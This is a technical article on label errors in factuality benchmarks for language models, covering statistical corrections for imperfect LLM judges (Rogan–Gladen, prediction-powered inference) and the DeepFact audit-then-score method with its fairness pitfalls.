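The same model looks like a better detector of wrong labels on a benchmark that has more of them. This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Nahum and colleagues' ensemble disputed 98 of the 556 labels that ended up counted as correct, a false-alarm rate of 18%. The cybersecurity audit had a false-alarm rate of only about 1.5%, but its flags were about half as precise because confirmed errors were much rarer.

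The models' task also matters. Nahum and colleagues gave the models the source text, so any confident conflict with a label came from a model that had the evidence. In the cybersecurity study, the models often had to respond without the documents that would settle the answer, and half of them can easily make the same mistake on a hard question. AthenaBench, which consists mostly of analytical questions such as severity ratings, produced 795 of the 1,140 flags. Four of the ten models were specialised cybersecurity models, three of them with only 8 billion parameters, and each one's vote counted as much as GPT-5.4's.

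Giving stronger models more influence can help a great deal in finding wrong labels. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. For each question, they tested whether stronger models were more or less likely to give the reference answer. If stronger models do worse, the reference answer is probably wrong, because they should still do better than weaker models on a question that is merely hard.

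Of the 200 most suspicious questions by this measure, 95% had a wrong reference answer. Ranking questions by how many of the 114 models disagreed gave 73.5%, and counting only the ten best models gave 91.5%. These figures may be too high, because strong models helped both to select the questions and to check them. GPT-5.4 decided which reference answers were wrong by combining the judgments of several strong models.

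A model can also dispute a correct label because it applies a different rule. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied 900 chatbot answers to questions that came with short reference answers. Human annotators were asked only whether each answer was factually correct. If the reference answer is "Paris" and the chatbot answers "Paris, which lies on the Seine", the answer is true, but the reference doesn't support the part about the river. Judge models told to look for support in the reference often marked such answers as hallucinated. Prompting the judges with the annotators' rule brought their labels closer to the human labels for most combinations of judge and chatbot. Using the reference-support prompt to flag errors would have sent people to re-check many labels that were already right.

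Flags can have high precision and still miss many of the errors. Land and Bikel flagged 874 questions, of which 81% (about 700) had a wrong answer or no single right one. The rate among unflagged questions was only 3%, but there were over 18,000 of them, so the flags missed about 550 such questions.

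## Computing scores when the labels are imperfect

No audit finds every wrong label. Land and Bikel's flags missed about 550 faulty questions, so researchers who use such a benchmark have to work out how the remaining errors affect model scores. Random errors lower the scores of good models but mostly preserve their ranking. However, a model that makes the same errors as the labels can rank above a better model.

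### Random errors

Suppose each claim has two possible labels, the reference label is wrong with probability *e*, and a model gives the right label with probability *a*. If the model's mistakes are independent of the label errors, it matches the reference label when both are right or both are wrong:

observed accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%. A model that is right on 95% of claims scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%.

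The five-point gap between these models has shrunk to four points. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, gaps are multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, so the models stay in the same order as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. But a smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance, so with 10% label errors a researcher needs about 50% more claims to detect the same difference.

The formula can also help detect when a model's mistakes aren't independent of the label errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect model would score about 90%, so a score of 94% probably means the two are related.

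Several studies have found that label errors leave model rankings mostly intact. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a coding benchmark, notes in an appendix that the same wrong labels affect every model's score, so much of their effect cancels when two models are compared. Treating the errors as separate for each model would overstate the uncertainty in the gap between two models' scores by a factor of 1.8 to 3. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimates that models would score higher on translated questions without translation errors, but that their ranking would hardly change.

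*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) flipped labels at random in 1,000 simulations. The average rank correlation with the original order stayed between 0.93 and 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The paper acknowledges that this does not rule out systematic bias. Random flips can't show what happens when one model shares the labels' errors and another doesn't.

### Errors that a model shares with the labels

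Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 claims are mislabelled. Model A is right on 95% of the correctly labelled claims and 95% of the mislabelled ones. Model B is slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled claims and gives the benchmark's wrong label to 60 of the mislabelled ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 900 correctly labelled claims | 855 | 840 |
| Right on the 100 mislabelled claims | 95 | 40 |
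| True accuracy | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 880 of 1,000 (88%) |
| Matches with the reference labels | 855 + 5 = 860 (86%) | 840 + 60 = 900 (90%) |

Model B scores four points higher than Model A on the benchmark, although its true accuracy is seven points lower. Model A gets 15 more correctly labelled claims right than Model B, and 55 more mislabelled claims. The benchmark subtracts the 55 instead of adding it, because it counts every right answer on a mislabelled claim as an error. The order reverses whenever the better model's lead on the mislabelled claims is larger than its lead on the rest.

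A reversal in ranking therefore becomes more likely as the share of mislabelled items grows. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) showed this with image collections. As the researchers removed correctly labelled images at random until only the mislabelled ones were left, some models changed places in the ranking.

A model can learn such errors from training labels, which may be why DeBERTa fell in rank when Nahum and colleagues corrected their test labels. A model can also share errors with another model that supplies the reference labels. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the most accurate model from each provider judged other models by comparing their answers with its own. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

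### Correcting a score with known error rates

If a model rater labels the claims in a text and makes more mistakes in one direction than the other, the estimated share of supported claims will also be wrong. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for a similar problem, estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Let *t* be the share of supported claims that the rater accepts, and *u* the share of unsupported claims that it accepts by mistake. If a share *s* of all claims is supported, the rater accepts a share *p* = *st* + (1 − *s*)*u*. Solving for *s* gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

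*s* = (*p* − *u*) / (*t* − *u*)

To use it, researchers have to estimate *t* and *u* from claims that people have also labelled. Suppose a model labels 10,200 claims, and people check a random sample of 200.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| People: supported | 136 | 24 |
| People: unsupported | 4 | 36 |

The model accepts 136 of the 160 supported claims, so *t* is 85%. It accepts 4 of the 40 unsupported claims, so *u* is 10%. If it accepts 72% of the other 10,000 claims, the corrected share is (0.72 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10), or 82.7%.

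*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for chance variation in *p*, *t* and *u*. Labelling more claims with the model reduces only the variation in *p*. Dividing by *t* − *u* magnifies the variation in all three, so the interval becomes very wide for a rater that accepts supported and unsupported claims at similar rates.

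*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether points raised by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If it labelled 10% of a larger set similar, the corrected share would be about 8%. At such low rates, the result depends heavily on the three dissimilar pairs it misclassified.

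The researchers had to assume that these error rates held across all 65,704 pairs. They calculated intervals by resampling whole papers, because pairs from the same paper are not independent. Claims from the same biography aren't independent either, so a factuality study should resample whole texts.

### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. The method measures how far the model's total is from the human total in a random sample of claims, then adjusts the model's score for the rest by that amount, without estimating the two error rates separately.

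In the example, people accepted 160 of the 200 checked claims and the model accepted 140, so the model's acceptance rate was ten percentage points too low. Adding ten points to its 72% rate on the other claims gives 82%.

A later version, PPI++, starts with the share of the sample that people accepted, here 80%. The model accepted 70% of the sample and 72% of the other claims, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too few supported claims. PPI++ therefore adds a fraction of this two-point difference to the human figure. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the fraction that makes the estimate least variable. In this example the fraction is 0.56, so the estimate is 81.1%.

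The table compares the methods, using simple intervals that treat the claims as independent.

| Method | Share supported | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels, uncorrected | 72.0% | 71.1% to 72.9% |
| 200 human labels alone | 80.0% | 74.5% to 85.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 82.7% | 76.1% to 89.2% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 82.0% | 76.9% to 87.1% |
| PPI++ | 81.1% | 76.9% to 85.3% |

The uncorrected score has by far the narrowest interval, but the interval's width reflects only the number of claims, not the model's bias. The Rogan–Gladen interval is wider than the one from the human labels alone, so adding the 10,000 model labels made the estimate less precise here.

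Prediction-powered inference makes no assumption about how the model errs, but people have to check a random sample of the same material. The Rogan–Gladen formula can use a sample with a different share of supported claims, as long as the model's error rates are the same in the sample and the full material.

Suppose a researcher reuses the 200 checked claims for a new text in which only 40% of claims are supported. With the same error rates, the model accepts 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.10, or 40%, of the claims. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 40%, while prediction-powered inference adds the old ten-point correction and gives 50%. Lee and colleagues chose the Rogan–Gladen formula for this reason. The advantage depends on the model's error rates staying the same on the new text, and they often change.

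### How well the corrections performed

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model. The researchers used a random 10% of the human votes for the corrections, repeated this 1,000 times, and counted how often a 90% interval contained the true win rate.

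Intervals computed from uncorrected judgments almost always contained the true rate in one case and never did in several others. PPI++ intervals contained the true rate close to the intended 90% of the time in every case and were 27 to 30 points wide. Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true rate, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them nearly useless.

The human votes might have done as well without a judge. A tenth of each data set is only 41 to 49 votes, for which the usual formula gives an interval about 24 to 26 points wide. PPI++ made the judges' results valid here but apparently saved no human work, because the judges were poor. In half of the cases, *t* − *u* was only 0.14, where 0 means guessing.

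Lee and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, their 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, so the correction worked as intended. But none of the seven judges they examined there, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than a score from the human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

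By their formula, a judge that makes both kinds of error equally often must be right at least 85% of the time before Rogan–Gladen can beat human labels alone. At 85%, it helps only when about half of the claims are supported. A judge that is right 90% of the time helps when between 17% and 83% of claims are supported. The share of supported claims in many chatbots' answers on familiar subjects would fall outside that range.

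Choi, Kuai and colleagues reached a similar result with newer models in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026). Eight models judged one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, for a total of 56 pairings on each of two benchmarks. Using the judge would have reduced the number of human labels needed in 6 pairings on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images. These counts favor the judges, because they ignore the cost of running the judge and of finding enough wrong answers for people to check.

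Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often as Sonnet 5.

Both of these results are for the Rogan–Gladen approach. With enough human labels, PPI++ should not do worse than those labels alone, because it can reduce the weight it gives the model to zero. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses a formula for how much it gains:

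effective sample = *m* / (1 − *r*²(1 − *m*/*N*))

Here *m* is the number of claims that people checked, *N* is the total number of claims, and *r* is the correlation between the model's labels and the human labels. In the example *r*² is 0.43, so 200 human labels combined with the model's labels are as informative as about 345 human labels alone. Even an unlimited number of model labels would raise this only to 350.

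Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends that a judge have an *r*² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6 when there are two labels. He considers a judge with an *r*² below 0.2 not worth using. He also recommends at least 30 human labels for each system being compared.

A correction can still be needed when a judge agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, the false positive rate for a difference between two groups was about 37% with a judge whose kappa was 0.81, rather than the intended 5%. A judge with high overall agreement can still slightly favour one group, and with enough data that bias will produce a statistically significant difference. The corrected tests kept the false positive rate close to 5% as long as people had checked a random sample.

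Corrected scores may still rank systems imperfectly. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) applied prediction-powered inference with 5% of the items labelled. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.77 on GPQA, which contains difficult science questions, and 0.79 on Omni-MATH, which contains mathematics problems.

Careful sampling can also give a more accurate estimate from the same number of human labels, without any judge. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence and sampled from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error in the model's estimated accuracy was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Drawing equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.6 points because some groups were tiny.

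### Comparing two systems

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring a rater's error rates once and using them for every system can produce badly wrong estimates. Two judges marked the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The table gives its estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

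| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Both judges put the worse model ahead, and correcting with shared error rates made the mistake much larger. For Mistral Large, *t* − *u* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, so a single pair of error rates could not describe both. Using separate rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but dividing by 0.09 multiplies errors by about eleven, which made the interval too wide to use. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated the lead by about ten points with Mistral Large as judge and nine with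 Gemma 4. Gemma 4 also underrated Gemma 3, so a judge does not always favour its own family.

On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, PPI++ estimated the difference between them to within about a point. The uncorrected scores and the shared correction both still showed a false lead for Qwen. Fiedler recommends measuring *t* − *u* for each system before relying on any corrected comparison, and making a weaker claim if the values are low or far apart.

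### When the checked sample is wrong

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. Suppose 80% of claims are supported, the model has the same error rates as before, and people mislabel 5% of supported claims and 5% of unsupported ones, independently of the model. People will then label 77% of claims supported. Both corrections will also give 77%, apart from chance, because they estimate the share of all claims that people would label supported. Adding more model labels won't bring the figure closer to 80%, and the interval doesn't account for the human error.

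The estimate is further off if the researcher reuses the error rates. Of every 23 claims that people label unsupported, 4 are actually supported, and the model accepts most of those 4, so it seems to accept 23% of unsupported claims when the true figure is 10%. For the text in which 40% of claims are supported, the Rogan–Gladen correction would then give 28%.

If someone has re-checked enough human labels to estimate the annotators' error rates, the researcher can apply the formula to those labels first. In this example, (0.77 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) gives the correct 80%. Choi and colleagues also extend their method to imperfect human checks. But if the re-checkers make the same mistakes as the annotators, the re-check will underestimate the error rates.

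Another approach uses three or more imperfect raters and no trusted labels. Suppose each rater is as likely to mislabel a true claim as a false one, and the raters make errors independently. Raters 1 and 2 agree on 82% of claims, and each agrees with rater 3 on 74%. If their accuracies are *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, then 2 × 0.82 − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1), and the other two pairs give equations of the same form. Solving the three equations gives 90% accuracy for raters 1 and 2 and 80% for rater 3.

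The weak point is the assumption that raters make errors independently. If raters 1 and 2 are similar models that share many errors, they might agree on 95% of claims. The same equations would then estimate accuracy at 97% for both and 75% for rater 3, who might be a person. Llama and GPT-4o apparently shared errors of this kind at TREC.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, weaken the assumption by allowing raters to share errors if measurable features of the text, such as its length or difficulty, account for them. They also provide tests that can reveal some violations. The method is useful where trusted labels are impossible to get, but it relies on an assumption that is difficult to verify.

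### Combining model and crowd ratings

These corrections improve a total score but don't show which labels are wrong. Researchers can improve the labels themselves by having models and people vote on each claim. Zeng, La Barbera and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Combining Large Language Models and Crowdsourcing for Hybrid Human-AI Misinformation Detection*, using 120 political statements from 2022, 20 for each of PolitiFact's six levels. In this experiment, which Roitero, Soprano and colleagues summarised, the models were right on 70% of statements, the crowd on 82% and the best combination on 87.5%.

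Ten workers from Prolific rated each statement. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which date from 2018 to 2020 and are far weaker than current ones. The researchers trained them on other PolitiFact statements, and the models apparently judged each statement from its wording, without evidence.

Those figures merge the levels into true and false. Zeng and colleagues combined the two groups in seven ways. Six did worse than the crowd alone, getting 92 to 96 statements right compared with the crowd's 98. Only Meta Vote did better, with 105. It forms every possible subgroup of voters, takes a plain vote and a confidence-weighted vote in each, and then takes the majority of all the results.

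This is weak evidence for Meta Vote. Even if Meta Vote corrected seven of the crowd's mistakes and made no new ones, the best of seven methods could do that well by chance up to about one time in ten. The researchers do not explain why it should get ten more statements right than a plain vote of the same people and models. It also did slightly worse than the crowd on the six-level scale.

The six failures are easier to explain. Suppose a person who is right 82% of the time votes with two models, and all three err independently. If each model is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 83% of the time. If each model is right 65% of the time, the majority is right only 80% of the time, which is worse than the person alone. If the two models are right 70% of the time but always give the same answer, they outvote the person whenever they disagree, and the majority is right only 70% of the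 time.

Combining model and human labels helps when the raters are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. If one rater is clearly better, its labels should count for more, and researchers should choose the weights using claims that aren't in the final test. A strong current model may be more accurate than the crowd.

### What a published score should state

Arawjo and Fiedler both provide reporting checklists for scores from model judges. Adapted to factuality, they come down to five items:

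- The evidence source and its date. Changing from web search to Wikipedia lowered scores by about 20 points in the tests by Amatya and colleagues.
- The rater's exact version and its prompt. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a Gemini judge and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ordered about 8 of 45 pairs of models differently on one benchmark. With Sonnet 4.6 in place of 4.5, the number was about 13, although answers that had been cut off may explain some of these differences.
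- Both error rates, *t* and *u*, for each system in a comparison.
- The checked sample, including its size, how the researchers drew it, who labelled it and how often those people agreed. Nobody should have used these claims to improve the rater's prompt, because the rater would then look more accurate on them than it is on the rest.
- The interval, the correction behind it, and the sources of variation it covers.

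For the invented example, the report might read as follows:

PPI++ estimates that English Wikipedia, as of 1 June 2026, supports 81% of the 10,200 claims (95% interval 77% to 85%, treating claims as independent). The rater, whose version and prompt are in the appendix, accepted 72% of the claims that people did not check. Two annotators separately labelled 200 randomly chosen claims, agreed on 91%, and settled the rest by discussion. The rater accepted 85% of the claims they labelled supported and 10% of those they labelled unsupported. The interval does not account for annotator errors.

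## Revising labels when experts also make mistakes

A re-check shows how often annotators are wrong only if the re-checkers are more reliable, and such people are hard to find when the annotators are already the best qualified available. Researchers can instead slip in claims whose correct labels they already know. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this with specialists checking research reports in their own fields. Working alone, the specialists labelled 60.8% of the test claims correctly. After models were allowed to dispute the labels, with the specialists judging the disputes, accuracy on the test claims rose to 90.9%.

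The reports came from "deep research" systems, which search the literature and write long answers to specialised questions. One report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult one can take hours to check. Raters judged whole sentences against all the public literature, not just the sources a report cited. A sentence counted as supported only if every part of it had support and no equally credible source contradicted it.

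The specialists were PhD students with at least one first-author paper in their field. The fields ranged from control theory to public health. Each specialist wrote six research questions and then chose, from the resulting reports, the three they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, which implies only five specialists.

### Claims with known answers

The test claims, which the paper calls micro-golds, are a harder version of the gold questions that catch careless crowd workers. To make unsupported ones, Huang and colleagues took real sentences from the reports and planted errors of three kinds, modelled on mistakes they had seen such systems make:

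- Collection errors concern the source. One original sentence credited a 2025 paper with a finding about resistance genes in soil and a 2012 paper with another, and the altered version swapped the two papers.
- Analysis errors misstate the evidence. "About one per 1,000 bacterial cells" became one in every 300.
- Generalisation errors stretch a finding. A study of 245 Duolingo learners found that perseverance was among the factors linked to better listening scores, and the altered sentence made it the primary one.

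This method took little work because the researchers only had to confirm that each change had introduced an error. To make supported test claims, they chose narrow statements, such as a single statistic, that had an explicit citation. A model checked that the cited source backed the statement, and then a person confirmed it.

The researchers hid these claims among the others and told the specialists that full payment depended on passing hidden tests. When the specialists later saw the test claims and how each was made, they confirmed 142 of the 143 labels (99.3%).

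### What the 60.8% measures

The plan was to use four unsupported claims for every supported one, but the test set contains 120 planted errors and 23 supported claims, which is closer to five to one. The specialists labelled 87 of the 143 claims correctly (61%), while a rater who marked every claim "unsupported" would have got 120 right (84%).

The overall figure therefore mostly reflects how often the specialists noticed planted errors. The paper doesn't give separate results for the two kinds of claim, but the total implies that the specialists caught between 53% and 73% of the 120 errors. They caught 64 if they accepted all 23 supported claims, and 87 if they wrongly rejected all 23.

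The specialists' 39% error rate on the test set can't be applied to their ordinary labels, because the planted errors made unsupported claims more common in the test set. Among the test-set claims without planted errors, 27% were unsupported. Suppose the specialists were right on 21 of the 23 supported test claims, which would mean they were right on 66 of the 120 errors. If they made mistakes at the same rates on a set where 27% of claims were unsupported, their accuracy would be about 81%. This only illustrates how much the mix of claims matters, since natural errors may be easier or harder to notice than planted ones. Missing nearly half of the unsupported claims would still be a serious fault in a factuality benchmark.

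Time pressure probably contributed. The whole project took a little over 400 hours of expert work. Even if all of it had gone into the 621 test claims, the average first label would have taken about 25 minutes, far less than a difficult claim needs. The result measures how well specialists do in a realistic amount of time, and they might have done better with a day for each claim.

### Audit-then-score

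In an ordinary benchmark, the reference labels are fixed before any model takes the test. Huang and colleagues' alternative, *audit-then-score*, stores a written rationale with each label and allows models to challenge it:

1. A model, called the challenger, labels every claim and gives reasons.
2. Wherever its label differs from the benchmark's, it submits its label and evidence as a proposal.
3. An auditor, who may be a person or another model, compares the proposal with the existing rationale and accepts it if its evidence or reasoning is stronger.
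4. The accepted changes create a new version of the benchmark.
5. Only then is the challenger scored, using the new version.

Suppose a benchmark labels the claim that Edith Parrow was director of the observatory "supported", with the rationale that the passage places her there in the 1960s. A challenger rejects the claim and quotes the sentence that calls her the deputy. The auditor accepts the proposal, and version 2 labels the claim "unsupported" with the new rationale. The challenger then gets credit for an answer that would have lost it a point in a fixed benchmark.

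The specialists labelled the claims alone in the first of four rounds, then audited increasingly capable challengers in the other three. The first challenger was SmolAgents, a general search agent. The others were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own program, which reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about them. The underlying models date from 2025.

| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on test claims |
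|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents, GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | about 86% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The three audits together took about half as long as the first round of labelling. A project with less money could audit only some of the disputes. When the researchers replayed the process, auditing a random three quarters of the disputes in each round, final accuracy was 89.5%. Auditing half of them brought it to 85.3%.

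### Better auditing or better evidence

The rise from 60.8% to 90.9% could come from the specialists' skill as auditors or from the evidence that the models gave them. A table of decisions on the test claims helps to separate the two. Its totals match the first audit, and its percentages convert to these counts:

| Specialist alone | Model | Specialist after the audit | Test claims |
|---|---|---|---|
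| right | right | right | 64 |
| wrong | right | right | 32 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 8 |
| right | wrong | right | 19 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 4 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 16 |

The specialists started with 87 correct labels and ended with 115, 11 more than the 104 they would have had by copying the model every time. In the 63 cases where either the specialists' first label or the model's label was correct, but not both, the specialists chose the correct one 51 times (81%).

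But the model had the right answer in all 32 corrections. Under this procedure, the specialists had no reason to revisit mistakes they shared with the model, because those mistakes produced no dispute. A perfect auditor choosing between the specialists' labels and this model's would have reached 127.

After the third audit, 130 labels were correct. At least three of the 16 shared mistakes must therefore have been corrected later, presumably because a stronger model found something new. The other gains in later rounds could have come from better evidence or from better decisions about old disputes. The paper has no similar table for those rounds.

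In a separate experiment with models as auditors, a weaker model auditing a stronger one did about as well as the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's skill does, and that further improvement depends on stronger challengers. The counts are consistent with this, although the specialists clearly helped by rejecting bad proposals.

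Neither experiment shows how much the specialists would have improved without a model. They saw the same claims up to four times, and learning that a label is in dispute is a hint that it may be wrong. A comparison group that re-read the disputed claims without the model's reasons would have measured this effect. Specialists who merely became more suspicious would also have scored higher, because most of the test claims were unsupported. But suspicion can't explain all of the gain. To get 130 right, the specialists must have accepted at least ten of the 23 supported claims.

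### The test on ExpertQA

Huang and colleagues also ran DeepFact-Eval on older data sets and examined the disagreements. For one of these, *ExpertQA*, experts wrote questions and labelled each sentence of chatbots' answers. The researchers sampled 100 sentences labelled "definitely correct" and 100 labelled "definitely incorrect", and DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 90 of the 200 labels. Guessing would disagree with about 100 in such a balanced sample, so kappa is only 0.10. Either the program or the labels must be very poor on this sample.

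The researchers judged that 14 of the 90 sentences, such as a suggestion that the user narrow the question, made no checkable claim. From the other 76, they drew 30 at random for experts to label again without seeing either original label. The experts agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. One of the disputed sentences defined an in-memory database as one that does not keep data on disk. The original label was "definitely correct", but many such databases do save data to disk.

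The 95% confidence interval for 28 out of 30 is about 79% to 98%. Applying the experts' rate to all 76 disputes implies that about 71 of the 200 labels, or 35%, were wrong. The error rate for *ExpertQA* as a whole could be much lower, because the sample contains equal numbers of the two labels. If "definitely incorrect" is rare in the full data, a few mistakes by the original annotators could account for a large share of the sentences with that label.

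The result has other weaknesses. The experts could use language-model tools as well as search engines, so some of their 28 decisions may have relied on a model similar to the one under test. Nobody re-labelled any of the 110 sentences on which DeepFact-Eval and *ExpertQA* agreed. The researchers warn that many of the conflicts are hard to settle because *ExpertQA* has no written rationales.

The results were less one-sided on *SciFact*, a set of scientific claims that does include the evidence for each label. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of these cases, the researchers found that the benchmark's evidence did not justify its label. For the other 17, experts compared the benchmark's rationale with DeepFact-Eval's without knowing which was which. They favoured the benchmark in six cases and DeepFact-Eval in four, and could not decide in seven.

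From these results, the paper estimates DeepFact-Eval's accuracy on *SciFact* at 94.7%, up from 84.6%. The estimate counts DeepFact-Eval as correct on all 12 cases whose labels had poor evidence and on a share of the undecided cases. But a label can lack good evidence and still be right. If DeepFact-Eval were credited with only the four cases that the experts decided in its favor, its accuracy would be about 87%.

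### Persuasive but wrong rationales

An auditor who compares two rationales may choose the better-written one. A specialist's first label came with a brief justification, while a challenger could present a detailed case with several sources. The rule also lets the auditor choose a proposal for its coherence, and language models can write coherent arguments for false conclusions.

One of DeepFact-Eval's mistakes shows how this could happen. A report claimed that some researchers propose training special models to score long texts. DeepFact-Eval accepted the claim because it found a paper that describes an earlier study that way. The human annotator checked the earlier study and found that it had used existing language models as judges and had not trained any. An auditor who read only the paper DeepFact-Eval cited would probably have accepted the claim too.

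In the first audit, the model was wrong and the specialist right on 23 test claims. The specialists gave up their correct label on four of these (17%, with a confidence interval from about 7% to 37%). The rate may have differed in the later rounds, when the models were wrong less often but gave better arguments. In those rounds, the specialists spent about 30% as long on a disputed claim as on a first label, perhaps because they knew the material by then or had begun to trust the models.

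Other experiments give reason to worry about trust. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), the more people trusted an AI fact-checking system, the more likely they were to follow its advice and the less likely they were to use the underlying evidence. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people accepted more AI answers when they had a model-written explanation with the source document than when they had only the document.

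*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found, across ten experiments on checking AI-generated sentences, that people relied too much on assistance that included the model's label and confidence. Showing only search results and extracts from the evidence avoided this over-reliance. An audit could do the same by showing the challenger's sources before its label and argument.

### Labels that drift towards a model

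An audit that re-checks only disagreements can raise the challenger's score but never lower it. The revised labels also stay in the benchmark and affect other models' scores.

Suppose 900 of a benchmark's 1,000 labels are correct. Models A and B are each right on 80% of claims, and all errors are independent. Each model matches 720 of the correct labels and 20 of the wrong ones, for a score of 74%. Auditors then review the 260 labels that differ from Model A's answers. The model is right on 80 of these claims and wrong on 180. If the auditors accept 80% of its right answers and 17% of its wrong ones, as the specialists did in the first audit, they fix 64 wrong labels and replace 31 correct labels with wrong ones.

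| | Before A's audit | After A's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are right | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Model A's score | 74.0% | 83.5% |
| Model B's score | 74.0% | 76.0% |

The audit made the benchmark more accurate, but it also gave A a 7.5-point lead over B, an equally good model. B would get a similar boost from an audit of its own.

The main comparison in *DeepFact* has this problem. DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1, and the best competing program, GPT-Researcher, scored 69.1%. All of the programs were scored against the same labels, which the published version of Huang and colleagues' paper calls a frozen release. But DeepFact-Eval had challenged those labels in two rounds, while GPT-Researcher and the older programs, including SAFE and VeriScore, had no chance to challenge them. The researchers skipped audits for those programs because none had beaten DeepFact-Eval on the test claims.

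DeepFact-Eval is probably still the best of these programs. No audit could change the correct answers to the test claims, so its lead on those claims doesn't depend on its own proposals. SmolAgents had also challenged the labels but scored only 68.8%. The size of the 14-point lead is less certain, and smaller differences could be entirely due to the audits. For example, DeepFact-Eval scored 1.9 points higher with GPT-4.1 than with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had never challenged the labels.

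A fairer procedure would let every program in a comparison propose label changes, hide which program proposed each change, audit all the proposals together, and then score every program against the revised labels.

### Models that audit models

Huang and colleagues plan to use models as the main auditors and have experts check periodically. In their experiment with three models, the audited labels were always more accurate on the test claims than those of the model being audited. But two of the models ran on GPT-4.1, and two were versions of DeepFact-Eval, so they may well have shared some errors.

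In the first audit, the specialists' errors were largely unrelated to the model's. The specialists were wrong on 56 of the 143 test claims and the model on 39. Both were wrong on 16 claims, close to the roughly 15 expected if their errors were unrelated. This is a large part of why the audit worked, since nearly three quarters of the specialists' mistakes led to a dispute. Two similar models would share more errors, so comparing them would lead to fewer disputes about wrong labels.

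*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports a related problem in benchmarks that test whether models apply a written policy to a case. Agreement among a benchmark's parts was not enough to show that it was correct, because the parts could repeat the same error.

### The safeguards

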